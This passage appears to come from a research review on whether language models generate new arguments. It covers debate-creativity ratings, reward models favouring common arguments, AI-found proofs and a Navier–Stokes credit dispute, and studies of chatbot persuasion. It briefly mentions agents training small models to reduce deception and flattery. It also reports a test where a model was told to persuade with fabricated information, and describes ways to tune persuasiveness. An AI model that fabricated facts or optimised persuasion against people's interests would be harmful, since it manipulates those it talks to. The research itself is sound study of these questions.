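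*DEFINED* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include originality in its rating scheme. It presents a program that scores the creativity of debate speeches, trained on material from a Mandarin debating tournament. Its other seven dimensions are fluency, flexibility, logicality, relevance, effectiveness, clarity and appeal. Ten trained graduate annotators scored 120 speeches, taking over 40 minutes per speech, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.90 to 0.98.

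Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the raters' average rather than their agreement with one another, so this figure can't be compared directly with the lower ones from the other studies. If *k* raters' scores have an average correlation of *r*, alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With ten raters, an alpha of 0.90 requires a correlation of only about 0.47. A language model had also written half of the speeches to be of low or middling quality, and raters agree more easily when quality varies widely. Each rater could judge originality only against the arguments they knew.

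### Equal originality from a less varied source

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also had people rate originality. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side defends a motion and the other opposes it. Each debate had six turns. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were, picking a winner and scoring both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions.

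The model won 51.2 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most dimensions of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. Raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether that was the model or a person.

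Models can score the same as people for originality even though their main arguments are far less varied, because raters judge originality one debate at a time and variety can only be measured across a set of arguments.

Suppose 20 people each debate the Berlin proposal against the same model, and the model argues every time that the city should first pass the ban without fines. Each rater hears this argument once, finds it fairly fresh and gives it 70 for originality. The people make 20 different arguments, which also average 70, so the model scores as well as they do with only one argument. A rater would have to hear many debates on the same motion to notice the repetition.

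Doshi and Hauser found the same split in fiction in 2024. Readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had access to a language model's ideas, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

The two studies also differ in ways that could account for part of the gap. The five models in the essay study did not include Llama 3.1. A debater must respond to the opponent, so a model might produce more varied arguments against 20 different opponents than in response to 20 identical essay questions. Raters may also overrate the originality of a clear and confident speaker.

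A single overall score is no better at detecting repetition. For Project Debater, 15 people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its topic. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 of these speeches to test 23 language models as judges. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did, but scored machine-made ones lower than people did. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches from the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

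The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each of 76 topics. The best judges from each family of models rated these speeches above those of expert human debaters. The judges' scores for GPT-2 show that they don't reward text just because a machine wrote it. But they score each speech separately, so GPT-4.1 could make the same case in both speeches on a topic without lowering its scores.

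### Six automatic evaluators

Developers rely heavily on automatic evaluators because human ratings are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested whether six of these evaluators score common arguments above rare ones. Three are reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM were trained on general preference data, and the third was trained on people's preferences in creative writing. The other three use a language model as a judge. MT-Bench covers qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, WildBench uses a checklist written for each question, and the last scores each essay on the 15 dimensions from 2017 and averages the results.

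The researchers counted an argument as shared if another essay from the same group (human or model) in the same debate made it, and as unique otherwise. In 102 debates, both groups had essays of both kinds. The model essays came from the diversified prompt, which asks for a varied set. The result for a debate favoured shared arguments if essays that made them won most of their comparisons with essays that made unique ones. If the evaluators had no preference, this would happen in about half of the debates.

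In a second test, the researchers compared 550 pairs of human and model essays from 140 debates. The essays in each pair had equivalent main arguments, and the model essays came from the plain prompt. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the percentage of debates won by the shared argument, and the last two give the percentage won by the model.

| Evaluator | Shared argument wins, model essays | Shared argument wins, human essays | Model wins, whole essay | Model wins, main argument only |
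|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 72.3 | 74.7 | 100 | 84.3 |
| ArmoRM | 66.3 | 67.0 | 100 | 77.5 |
| MT-Bench | 69.4 | 64.3 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| WildBench | 64.0 | 70.3 | 89.5 | – |
| Argument quality (15 dimensions) | 63.7 | 62.0 | 96.2 | 62.7 |
| Creative writing | 61.8 | 59.3* | 50.7* | 55.0* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from 50 percent.

Every evaluator scored shared arguments higher. The difference was statistically significant for five of the six evaluators on human essays and for all six on model essays. The two general reward models still scored shared arguments higher when given only a one-sentence summary of the argument, so the way the essays were written doesn't explain the difference in those models' scores.

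The size of the effect is harder to judge because the percentages count debates, so a narrow win counts the same as a large one. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge for MT-Bench, WildBench and the 15 dimensions, so those three results are not independent. Several writers might also arrive at the same argument because it is the most sensible one, in which case an evaluator would be right to score it higher. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings of the essays to check this against.

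In the second test, model essays had a strong advantage even when the argument was the same. Both general reward models scored the model's essay higher in every debate. Its average score over the 15 dimensions was also higher in 96.2 percent of debates, but in only 62.7 percent when the judge saw just the main argument. Most of that advantage therefore comes from how the models develop and present the argument. Clear language, good order and answers to likely objections raise the score on those dimensions, while no dimension directly rewards an unusual reason. The creative-writing model showed no preference between human and model essays.

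The researchers also had a program paraphrase the human arguments, in case the evaluators were reacting to human wording. The share of debates in which the model's version scored higher then fell from 84 to 78 percent with Skywork and from 87 to 78 percent with MT-Bench, but rose from 78 to 85 percent with ArmoRM. Wording therefore explains little of the model's advantage.

However, the set-up puts the human essays at a disadvantage, because the reward models scored each essay as if a chatbot had written it in reply to the debate question. A reasonable newspaper opinion piece may approach the question indirectly, through a story or a single case, which makes it a poor chatbot answer.

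### Why models converge

Learning to predict text should not by itself make models converge on common arguments. A perfect predictor would make each argument as often as the people whose text it learned from do. If 40 percent of human essays on hygiene recommended moderation, so would 40 percent of the model's essays.

The way a program picks words from the model's probabilities can reduce this variety. Most programs have a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the probability *pᵢ* of option *i* becomes *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*). Suppose a model gives one argument a probability of 40 percent and six others 10 percent each. A temperature of 1 leaves these figures unchanged, but at 0.5 the most likely argument rises to 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73 percent. Real programs apply the formula to one word at a time, so the effect on whole arguments is less exact. Models from different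 companies learn from much the same public text, which would help to explain why they also produce the same arguments most often.

The second proposed cause is preference tuning, the stage in which developers adjust a model to score higher with a reward model. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour. If *p₀*(*y*) is the earlier probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

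*p*(*y*) = *p₀*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model makes one common argument half the time and five rarer ones 10 percent of the time each, and the common argument's reward is one point higher, which means raters would pick it over a rare one 73 percent of the time. Training raises its share from 50 to 88 percent with *β* = 0.5, and to 98 percent with *β* = 0.25. A moderate preference in single comparisons can thus remove nearly all of the variety.

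Researchers have tested this second cause by comparing models before and after tuning. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on human preferences gave less varied answers than models trained only on example answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by contrast, found that most of the loss of variety was only apparent. Neither study tested debate essays, so it is still unclear how much preference tuning narrows a model's arguments.

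Kim and colleagues used only finished models, and their evaluator test is indirect evidence about the effects of training. It shows that widely used reward models would push models towards common arguments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train with private reward models that may differ. Outsiders can't run the before-and-after comparison on these companies' leading models because the companies don't release the earlier versions.

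Safe hedging, the third proposed cause, may largely result from the second. Raters and company guidelines discourage one-sided answers on contested questions, so a model learns that balanced answers are rarely a bad choice. The essays fit this account. Telling models to vary their positions made the split between sides more even, but raised the share of essays with a strong stance only from 63.4 to 66.4 percent, still well below the human share.

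The researchers' instructions may have contributed. The models had to ground the essay in evidence and imagine having the knowledge of a thoughtful, well-informed person, which comes close to describing someone who sees both sides. To test the hedging explanation, researchers would need to give the same questions to a model before and after tuning and compare how often each version takes a strong stance.

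Convergence may also reinforce itself, because people publish text that models wrote and developers train the next models on it. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases first. But Wright and colleagues found that the variety of models' factual claims rose between 2022 and 2025, so this has not yet made models less varied overall.

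### Remedies and their cost

The diversified prompt drew out many arguments that the plain prompt didn't, so tuning seems to make rare arguments less likely without erasing them. Much of the work on remedies is about recovering these arguments without retraining the model.

The simplest way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. But Yang, Wenger and So found that more random sampling also adds text unlike anything people had written. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, so that it has to list less likely answers too. In creative writing this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, and in their tests it did not harm factual accuracy or safety. They attribute the loss of variety to raters' preference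 for familiar text.

Personas help less than the diversified prompt. Kim and colleagues counted the sub-arguments that had no equivalent in any other essay in the comparison. These made up 47 percent of sub-arguments in plain model essays, 51 percent in essays written from a human writer's profile, 66 percent with the diversified prompt and 86 percent in human essays. The persona essays weren't much closer to human essays in form either. Explicit reasoning took up 89 percent of their paragraphs, compared with 71.5 percent in human essays, which contain more explanation. The profile also included the writer's main argument, so the model didn't have to find one.

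Using several models produces a wider range of arguments, but the five models together still missed about a quarter of the distinct human arguments, nearly all of which only one writer had made. Several agents that run on the same model are further limited because they start from the same probabilities, even if their instructions differ. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, in which different models and prompts led to the same narrow set of research ideas.

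The evaluator test gives a rough idea of how much variety lowers measured quality. Among the essays from the diversified prompt, those with a unique argument lost to those with a shared one in 62 to 72 percent of debates, depending on the evaluator. A company that tracked quality with these evaluators would rate a more varied model slightly lower. Readers might disagree, particularly those who have already heard the common argument.

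Developers can also reward models for varied answers. Li and colleagues, in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), combined the usual quality score with a measure of how much each answer differs in meaning from the model's other answers to the same prompt. On instruction following and creative writing, their models gave better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone. Under this method, each answer's score depends on the other answers, information that Belluzzo and colleagues' raters lacked.

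The size of the bonus is hard to choose. In the example with one common and five rarer arguments, one extra point for each rare argument would cancel the raters' preference and return the common argument to 50 percent. A much larger bonus would reward any claim that the model's other answers don't contain, including "Nuclear weapons cause lung cancer".

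## New arguments in fields where results can be checked

Rewarding rare answers backfires when nothing separates rare insights from rare nonsense. In mathematics, software can separate them. The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof is also an argument, with premises and a chain of reasons leading to a claim, so proofs are the best place to look for new arguments by language models.

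### What Aaronson and Ambainis left open

Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of zeros and ones, using as few reads of the string as possible. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread a single read over many positions. If the string has a repeating pattern, as in Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring numbers, the quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads. Nobody knew whether it had a similar advantage on random strings, which almost never have such a pattern.

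The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned this into a question about polynomials. Earlier researchers had shown that the probability that a quantum computer answers yes after *T* reads is a polynomial in the bits, with degree at most 2*T* and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5*x₄* + 0.2*x₁x₂* + 0.1*x₃*. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bits 1 and 2 each have an influence of 0.02, and bit 3 has an influence of 0.01.

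Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however long the string is, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance and *d* is its degree. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, fill in its value, and repeat until the polynomial barely varied. It would need more reads than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

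For more than fifteen years, mathematicians proved only special cases of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and much weaker bounds. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls researchers who organised their whole research programmes around the problem. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019 but later withdrew it.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the conjecture in November 2026. David Turturean of PSI had built a system that ran many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a new bound of a small constant times *v*^(5/2)/*d*⁶. For degree 10 and the largest possible variance, this guarantees an influence of roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹, while a general bound from 2019 guaranteed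 only about 4 × 10⁻²². The gap widens as the degree grows.

### Old tools and new steps

The proof starts from certificates. A certificate for an input is a set of bits that settles the answer whatever the other bits are. If three people decide by majority and all vote yes, any two of their votes form a certificate of size 2. A fractional certificate spreads weight over the bits so that any set of changes that reverses the answer has a total weight of at least 1. In the voting example, a weight of one half on each vote is enough because reversing the result takes two changes, so the total weight is 1.5. Researchers had used this idea since 2013, and Agarwal and Ben-David had shown that a polynomial of degree *d* has fractional certificates whose total weight grows no faster than *d*².

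In 2023, Lovett and Zhang conjectured, roughly, that if every yes-input has a short certificate (a few bits that guarantee the answer), some bit must be influential. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain why this fails. Their explanation can be illustrated by a vote in which *n* voters are divided into small tribes and the answer is yes if any tribe is unanimously in favour. The votes of one unanimous tribe, about log *n* of them, certify a yes, but each voter's influence is only about (log *n*)/*n*. Certifying a no takes many more votes, because it requires a dissenter from every tribe.

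The new proof counts the costs on both sides. If *c*(*x*) is the cost of the certificate at input *x*, then for any yes-or-no function that is not constant,

largest influence ≥ 4 × E[1/*c*(*x*) on yes-inputs] × E[1/*c*(*x*) on no-inputs].

Each E averages over all inputs, counting those with the other answer as zero. For the tribes, the right-hand side is roughly 4 × 1/(2 log *n*) × (log *n*)/(2*n*) = 1/*n*, which is below the true influence, so the counterexample no longer applies.

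A similar statement using the maximum certificate complexity on each side already followed, up to polynomial factors, from an inequality published in 2005. Blanc and colleagues identify the averaging as the new part. The proof needs averages because it turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no function by checking whether its value exceeds a threshold. Inputs with values very close to the threshold have extremely high certificate complexity, which makes the maximum too large to be useful but can still leave the average small.

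The inequality in turn depends on a theorem about rearranging a set of strings. David Reimer proved in 2000 that if we choose, for each string, some bits that can flip without taking it out of the set, we can always rearrange the strings so that all the chosen bits flip. For example, in the set 00, 01 and 10, we can choose the first bit of 00 and 10 and the second bit of 01. The rearrangement 00 → 10, 10 → 01, 01 → 00 flips them all. The new theorem adds that the rearrangement can be chosen so that, for each bit, no more strings keep it than would leave the set if it were flipped. In the example, only 01 keeps its first bit, and only 01 would leave the set if that bit were flipped.

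To prove this, the model combines all possible rearrangements in a determinant, a sum in which some terms are added and others subtracted, so many cancel. Not every rearrangement that meets the new limit can be adjusted to flip the chosen bits as well, but at least one that survives the cancellation can. Reimer's proof also used linear algebra, but Blanc and colleagues describe the two proofs as entirely different.

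According to Turturean's timeline, copies of the model first retrieved Reimer's lemma and a related inequality from the literature and set a goal of finding a version for fractional certificates. They proposed the two-sided inequality before they had the rearrangement theorem that now supports it.

### How new the proof is

Blanc and his three co-authors were well placed to judge the ideas because they had settled a special case of the problem in August 2026. They wrote to PSI that the proof extends several existing lines of work and that everything "is brought together in a rather magical way". They took no payment from PSI or Anthropic.

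Aaronson and Ambainis had already stated the claim, and most of the tools were in print. Some of the reasoning that connects the tools to the claim is new. In Boden's terms this is mainly combinational creativity, but the combination required a new inequality and a stronger version of Reimer's lemma.

The evidence that the whole proof is new to the record is much better than the evidence for any essay in the debate study. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that a proof already existed in print, and that specialists had a 90 percent chance of finding it over years of work. Given that they found none, the chance that none existed is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1), or about 99.5 percent. The evidence for individual steps is weaker. Blanc and colleagues say only that "to our knowledge" even a simpler form of the inequality was unknown.

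An argument from a model can be new even if people could have found it. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture given some more years. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a different proof, using a consequence of the 2005 inequality.

Another proof from 2026 looks less like a combination of familiar parts. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. The day after the release, her husband published messages in which she called one of the constructions in OpenAI's proof "a completely new bizarre code" and said it was neither of the two codes she would have expected (Aaronson, 2026). She had only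 read the paper once, and found it almost impossible to follow without AI help.

### Who had the idea for Navier–Stokes

Lean confirms that an argument is valid, but not where its ideas came from. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how hard their origin is to establish. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem has versions with and without an outside force.

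Most experts leave the force out, according to Scientific American, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach in a private collaboration, with help from several language models. On 15 August 2026 they obtained infinite speeds under a smooth force in the Euler equations, the version without friction.

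On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It assigned different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem without a force. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and passed useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began.

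OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, and acknowledges that the pair obtained the forced Euler result first. It can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could not have influenced the system.

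Buckmaster thinks the choice of method is suspicious. According to Live Science, he said that hearing the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew was working that way. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. But he says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he isn't accusing anyone. He credits the ideas behind the approach to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

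The model could have got the idea of forcing from the official problem statement, from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, or from traces of the drafts in its training data. It could also have worked out much of the method itself. The finished proof might look the same in each case. Telling these cases apart would require searching the training data and the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged, all of which OpenAI holds.

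Even the rumour was useful, since it suggested that such problems were within reach and worth a great deal of computing power. The dispute is therefore about who contributed the ideas, not whether someone had already published the proof. An ordinary political argument has no drafts or dated announcements, so its origin would be even harder to trace.

### Research ideas with a score

Outside mathematics, researchers can sometimes check a result by experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It could then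 revise the method or build on another agent's.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 percent would score one half. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

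For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the best agent-written method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Thirty further runs that started from the human ideas did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction.

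The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not see their results and revise. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it benefits from luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The study also doesn't show that the winning methods were new. The variety of the agents' proposals stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores rose. The agents improved by testing and refining ideas, and the scores don't depend on whether someone had already published similar ideas.

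### Research proposals without one

Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone tests it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In Sarah Wang's rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so small differences between models mean little. But the newer models' results give no sign that progress in mathematics has improved this kind of judgement. Judges of novelty are similarly unstable.

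Language models' research ideas also converge, as their essays do. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from five language models in five agent set-ups, all of which instructed the models to be novel. The average embedding distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. Even ideas from different models were only 0.570 apart. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that ideas were similar across models and prompts. Four of the five models were fairly small open ones, but the ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, were even less varied than theirs. Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields without this gap in variety between models and humans.

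Unusual ideas are not necessarily good ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 model-written proposals with the work of human research communities. In blind reviews, experts rated the models' proposals below human papers from 2026, with the largest gap in expected chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. If the same holds for public debate, people may have had good reason to leave out many of the model arguments that matched no human essay.

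### What a checker supplies

Convergence and new proofs are compatible because a search succeeds if any one attempt works. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of working. Then 150 independent attempts have a 78 percent chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). A reliable checker can pick out any correct proof and discard the rest.

A weak judge removes most of this advantage. Of 150 attempts, 1.5 would be good on average. If a judge accepts 60 percent of good ideas and 40 percent of bad ones, it will accept 0.9 good ideas and 59.4 bad ones, so an accepted idea has only a 1.5 percent chance of being good. More attempts would mostly add more bad ideas.

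Arguments about values can be checked only in part. In the Berlin debate, a city can count cars, measure exhaust and test a policy such as a ban without fines, but no measurement determines how much a driver's freedom should count against a neighbour's health. Unlike mathematicians, who agree on their axioms before they start, people in a political dispute often disagree about the premises. An argument that introduces a new principle changes those premises, so the most original arguments are the hardest to check.

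Philosophy would offer the nearest test in a field where results can't be checked. Specialists know which objections are already in the literature, and can follow a long argument even if they reject its conclusion. In a fair test, they would not know which arguments came from models, and would judge separately whether each one is new and whether it is good. The results would still depend on how much the philosophers agreed with one another.

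The ability to connect distant sources should transfer to persuasion. A system that combines a lemma from 2000 with certificates from 2013 could also connect a German court ruling with traffic data from Oslo, and people could check each source. The scale of the search is harder to reproduce. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes effort cost "millions of dollars", while someone who asks a chatbot for an argument usually gets one attempt. A persuader could run many attempts and keep the arguments that change the most minds, but those arguments might be neither sound nor new.

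Mathematicians can also accept a proof before they understand it. Aaronson believed the proof of his own conjecture because Lean had verified it and experts had read it, which is close to the old argument from expert opinion. Listeners in a political conversation have no comparable check, so a new argument will usually persuade them only if they can follow it themselves.

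## Whether persuasion depends on new arguments

In *Novel argumentation and attitude change* (1978), the psychologists Vinokur and Burnstein argue that an argument changes people's minds if they accept it as valid and haven't already considered it. Under this account, called persuasive arguments theory, an argument must be new to the listener but need not be new to everyone. If the theory is right, a language model could persuade people with arguments that thousands of others have already made.

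### Why discussion makes groups more extreme

The theory explains group polarization, the tendency of people who lean the same way to hold more extreme views after discussing an issue than before. As *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) summarises the explanation, members of such a group know more arguments, or stronger ones, for the side they already favour, so most of what they hear from one another supports that side.

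Suppose three Berliners lean towards the car ban, and each person's opinion is the number of arguments they know for it minus the number they know against it, divided by the total number they know. All three know that cars pollute the air and that shops might lose customers. One also knows about noise, another about shade from trees and the third about safer cycling. Each starts with two arguments for the ban and one against, which gives an opinion of 1/3. After they talk, everyone knows four arguments for and one against, and the opinion rises to 3/5. If all three had known the same arguments from the start, talking would not have changed their opinions.

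Mäs and Flache built a more elaborate simulation in 2013. According to *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (2017), the simulated people weigh arguments on both sides but can consider only a limited number at once. When they also prefer to talk to people who agree with them, the population can split into opposing camps.

Vinokur and Burnstein directly tested whether novelty makes arguments more persuasive, using arguments people had given about "choice dilemmas", short problems in which a character must choose between a safe option and a riskier, more attractive one. In their first study, people found valid and novel arguments more persuasive than those that were valid but obvious or novel but invalid. In their second, people read sets of valid arguments, and their attitudes shifted in the direction the novel ones supported. But few people have firm opinions about an invented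 character's career or investments, so new arguments may have persuaded participants more easily than usual.

The main rival to persuasive arguments theory is social comparison, which holds that people adjust their opinions to compare well with others in the group. In a group that leans one way, both theories predict the same shift. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, on groups divided into similar-sized camps. Social comparison implies that the camps should move further apart, while persuasive arguments theory implies that they should move closer because each side hears arguments it doesn't know. The camps moved much closer together. The effect was weaker on popular topics, which fits persuasive arguments theory if people had already heard more of the arguments on those topics.

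Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that both processes matter, and that arguments mainly help produce shifts motivated by social comparison. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) criticizes both theories for always predicting polarization when like-minded people discuss a matter of judgement, whatever the spread of their initial opinions. The Berlin example suggests a partial answer. Burnstein and Vinokur's theory can predict that a group will not shift if its members all know the same arguments, but testing this requires a record of what each member knows.

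A later experiment, reported in *Silent minority* (Prahl, Van Swol and Kolb, 2017), controlled what people knew. It asked participants for their opinion of Donald Trump and gave them nine pieces of information about him, six unfavourable and three favourable. Participants then joined an online chat where most members had a negative opinion of him. The other members worked for the researchers and discussed either only information the participant had just read or only information the participant had not been given. The new information did not persuade people more than the familiar information. Attitudes became more extreme only among participants in the minority who heard the familiar information repeated.

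This is one experiment about one very famous man, and most people's opinion of him probably rests on much more than nine facts. Still, it counts against a simple version of the theory, in which unfamiliar information always persuades people more than familiar information.

### Replies that changed minds on Reddit

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied persuasion in ordinary debate, using posts on ChangeMyView from 2013 to 2015. They paired each reply that had changed the original poster's mind with the unsuccessful reply to the same post that had the most similar vocabulary, which gave 3,456 pairs for analysis and 807 for testing.

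The successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words (such as "exhaust" or "timetable") with the original post than the unsuccessful replies did, but their use of function words such as "the" and "of" was closer to the post's. The difference in content words remained after the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. A program that used only measures of overlap with the post picked the successful reply in 65.1 percent of the test pairs, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline method.

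Tan and colleagues treat unfamiliar content words as a possible signal of new information or a new perspective. A reply about bus timetables to a post about exhaust would share few of its words, but it could still raise an objection the poster has heard many times. The researchers don't claim that any of the patterns they found caused people to change their minds.

Two other findings fit somewhat better with the idea that arguments persuade more when they are new to the listener. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Late challengers may often repeat what others have said, though posters may also pay more attention to early replies. Posters were also more likely to change their minds when more people challenged them. But within a single branch of a discussion, where people generally stick to one argument, one challenger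 did better than several. This suggests that extra challengers help by bringing different arguments.

Language models seem to underrate novelty when they predict what will persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements with records of whether messages had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to topical overlap and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A developer who tested arguments on listeners simulated by a model would therefore tend to discard some that would persuade real people.

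### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The model had instructions to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

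Training and prompting raised persuasiveness more than model size or information about the listener did.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
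| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

A reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger one. Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and prompting by up to 27 percent.

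The researchers tried eight prompts, each based on a different theory of persuasion. The one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on listening and sharing experiences) both did worse than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these differences to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. The later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than ten under the other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with an average gain of 0.30 points. Claim density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that companies had trained themselves.

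Claim density may have risen since then. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The study did not compare the models under controlled conditions, so differences other than the model may have contributed to the increase.

The small effect of personalization is only weak evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on arguments being new to the listener. The models were given people's opinions, their reasons and in some cases their demographic details, but not a list of arguments those people had already heard, which would have made it easier to choose new ones.

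Facts that a model invents offer another indirect test, because they are almost certain to be new to the listener. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

### Expert persuaders against AI

A partly overlapping team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared models with people who argue professionally or in competitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of these, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions in writing for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The persuading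 models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were given the information prompt.

| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

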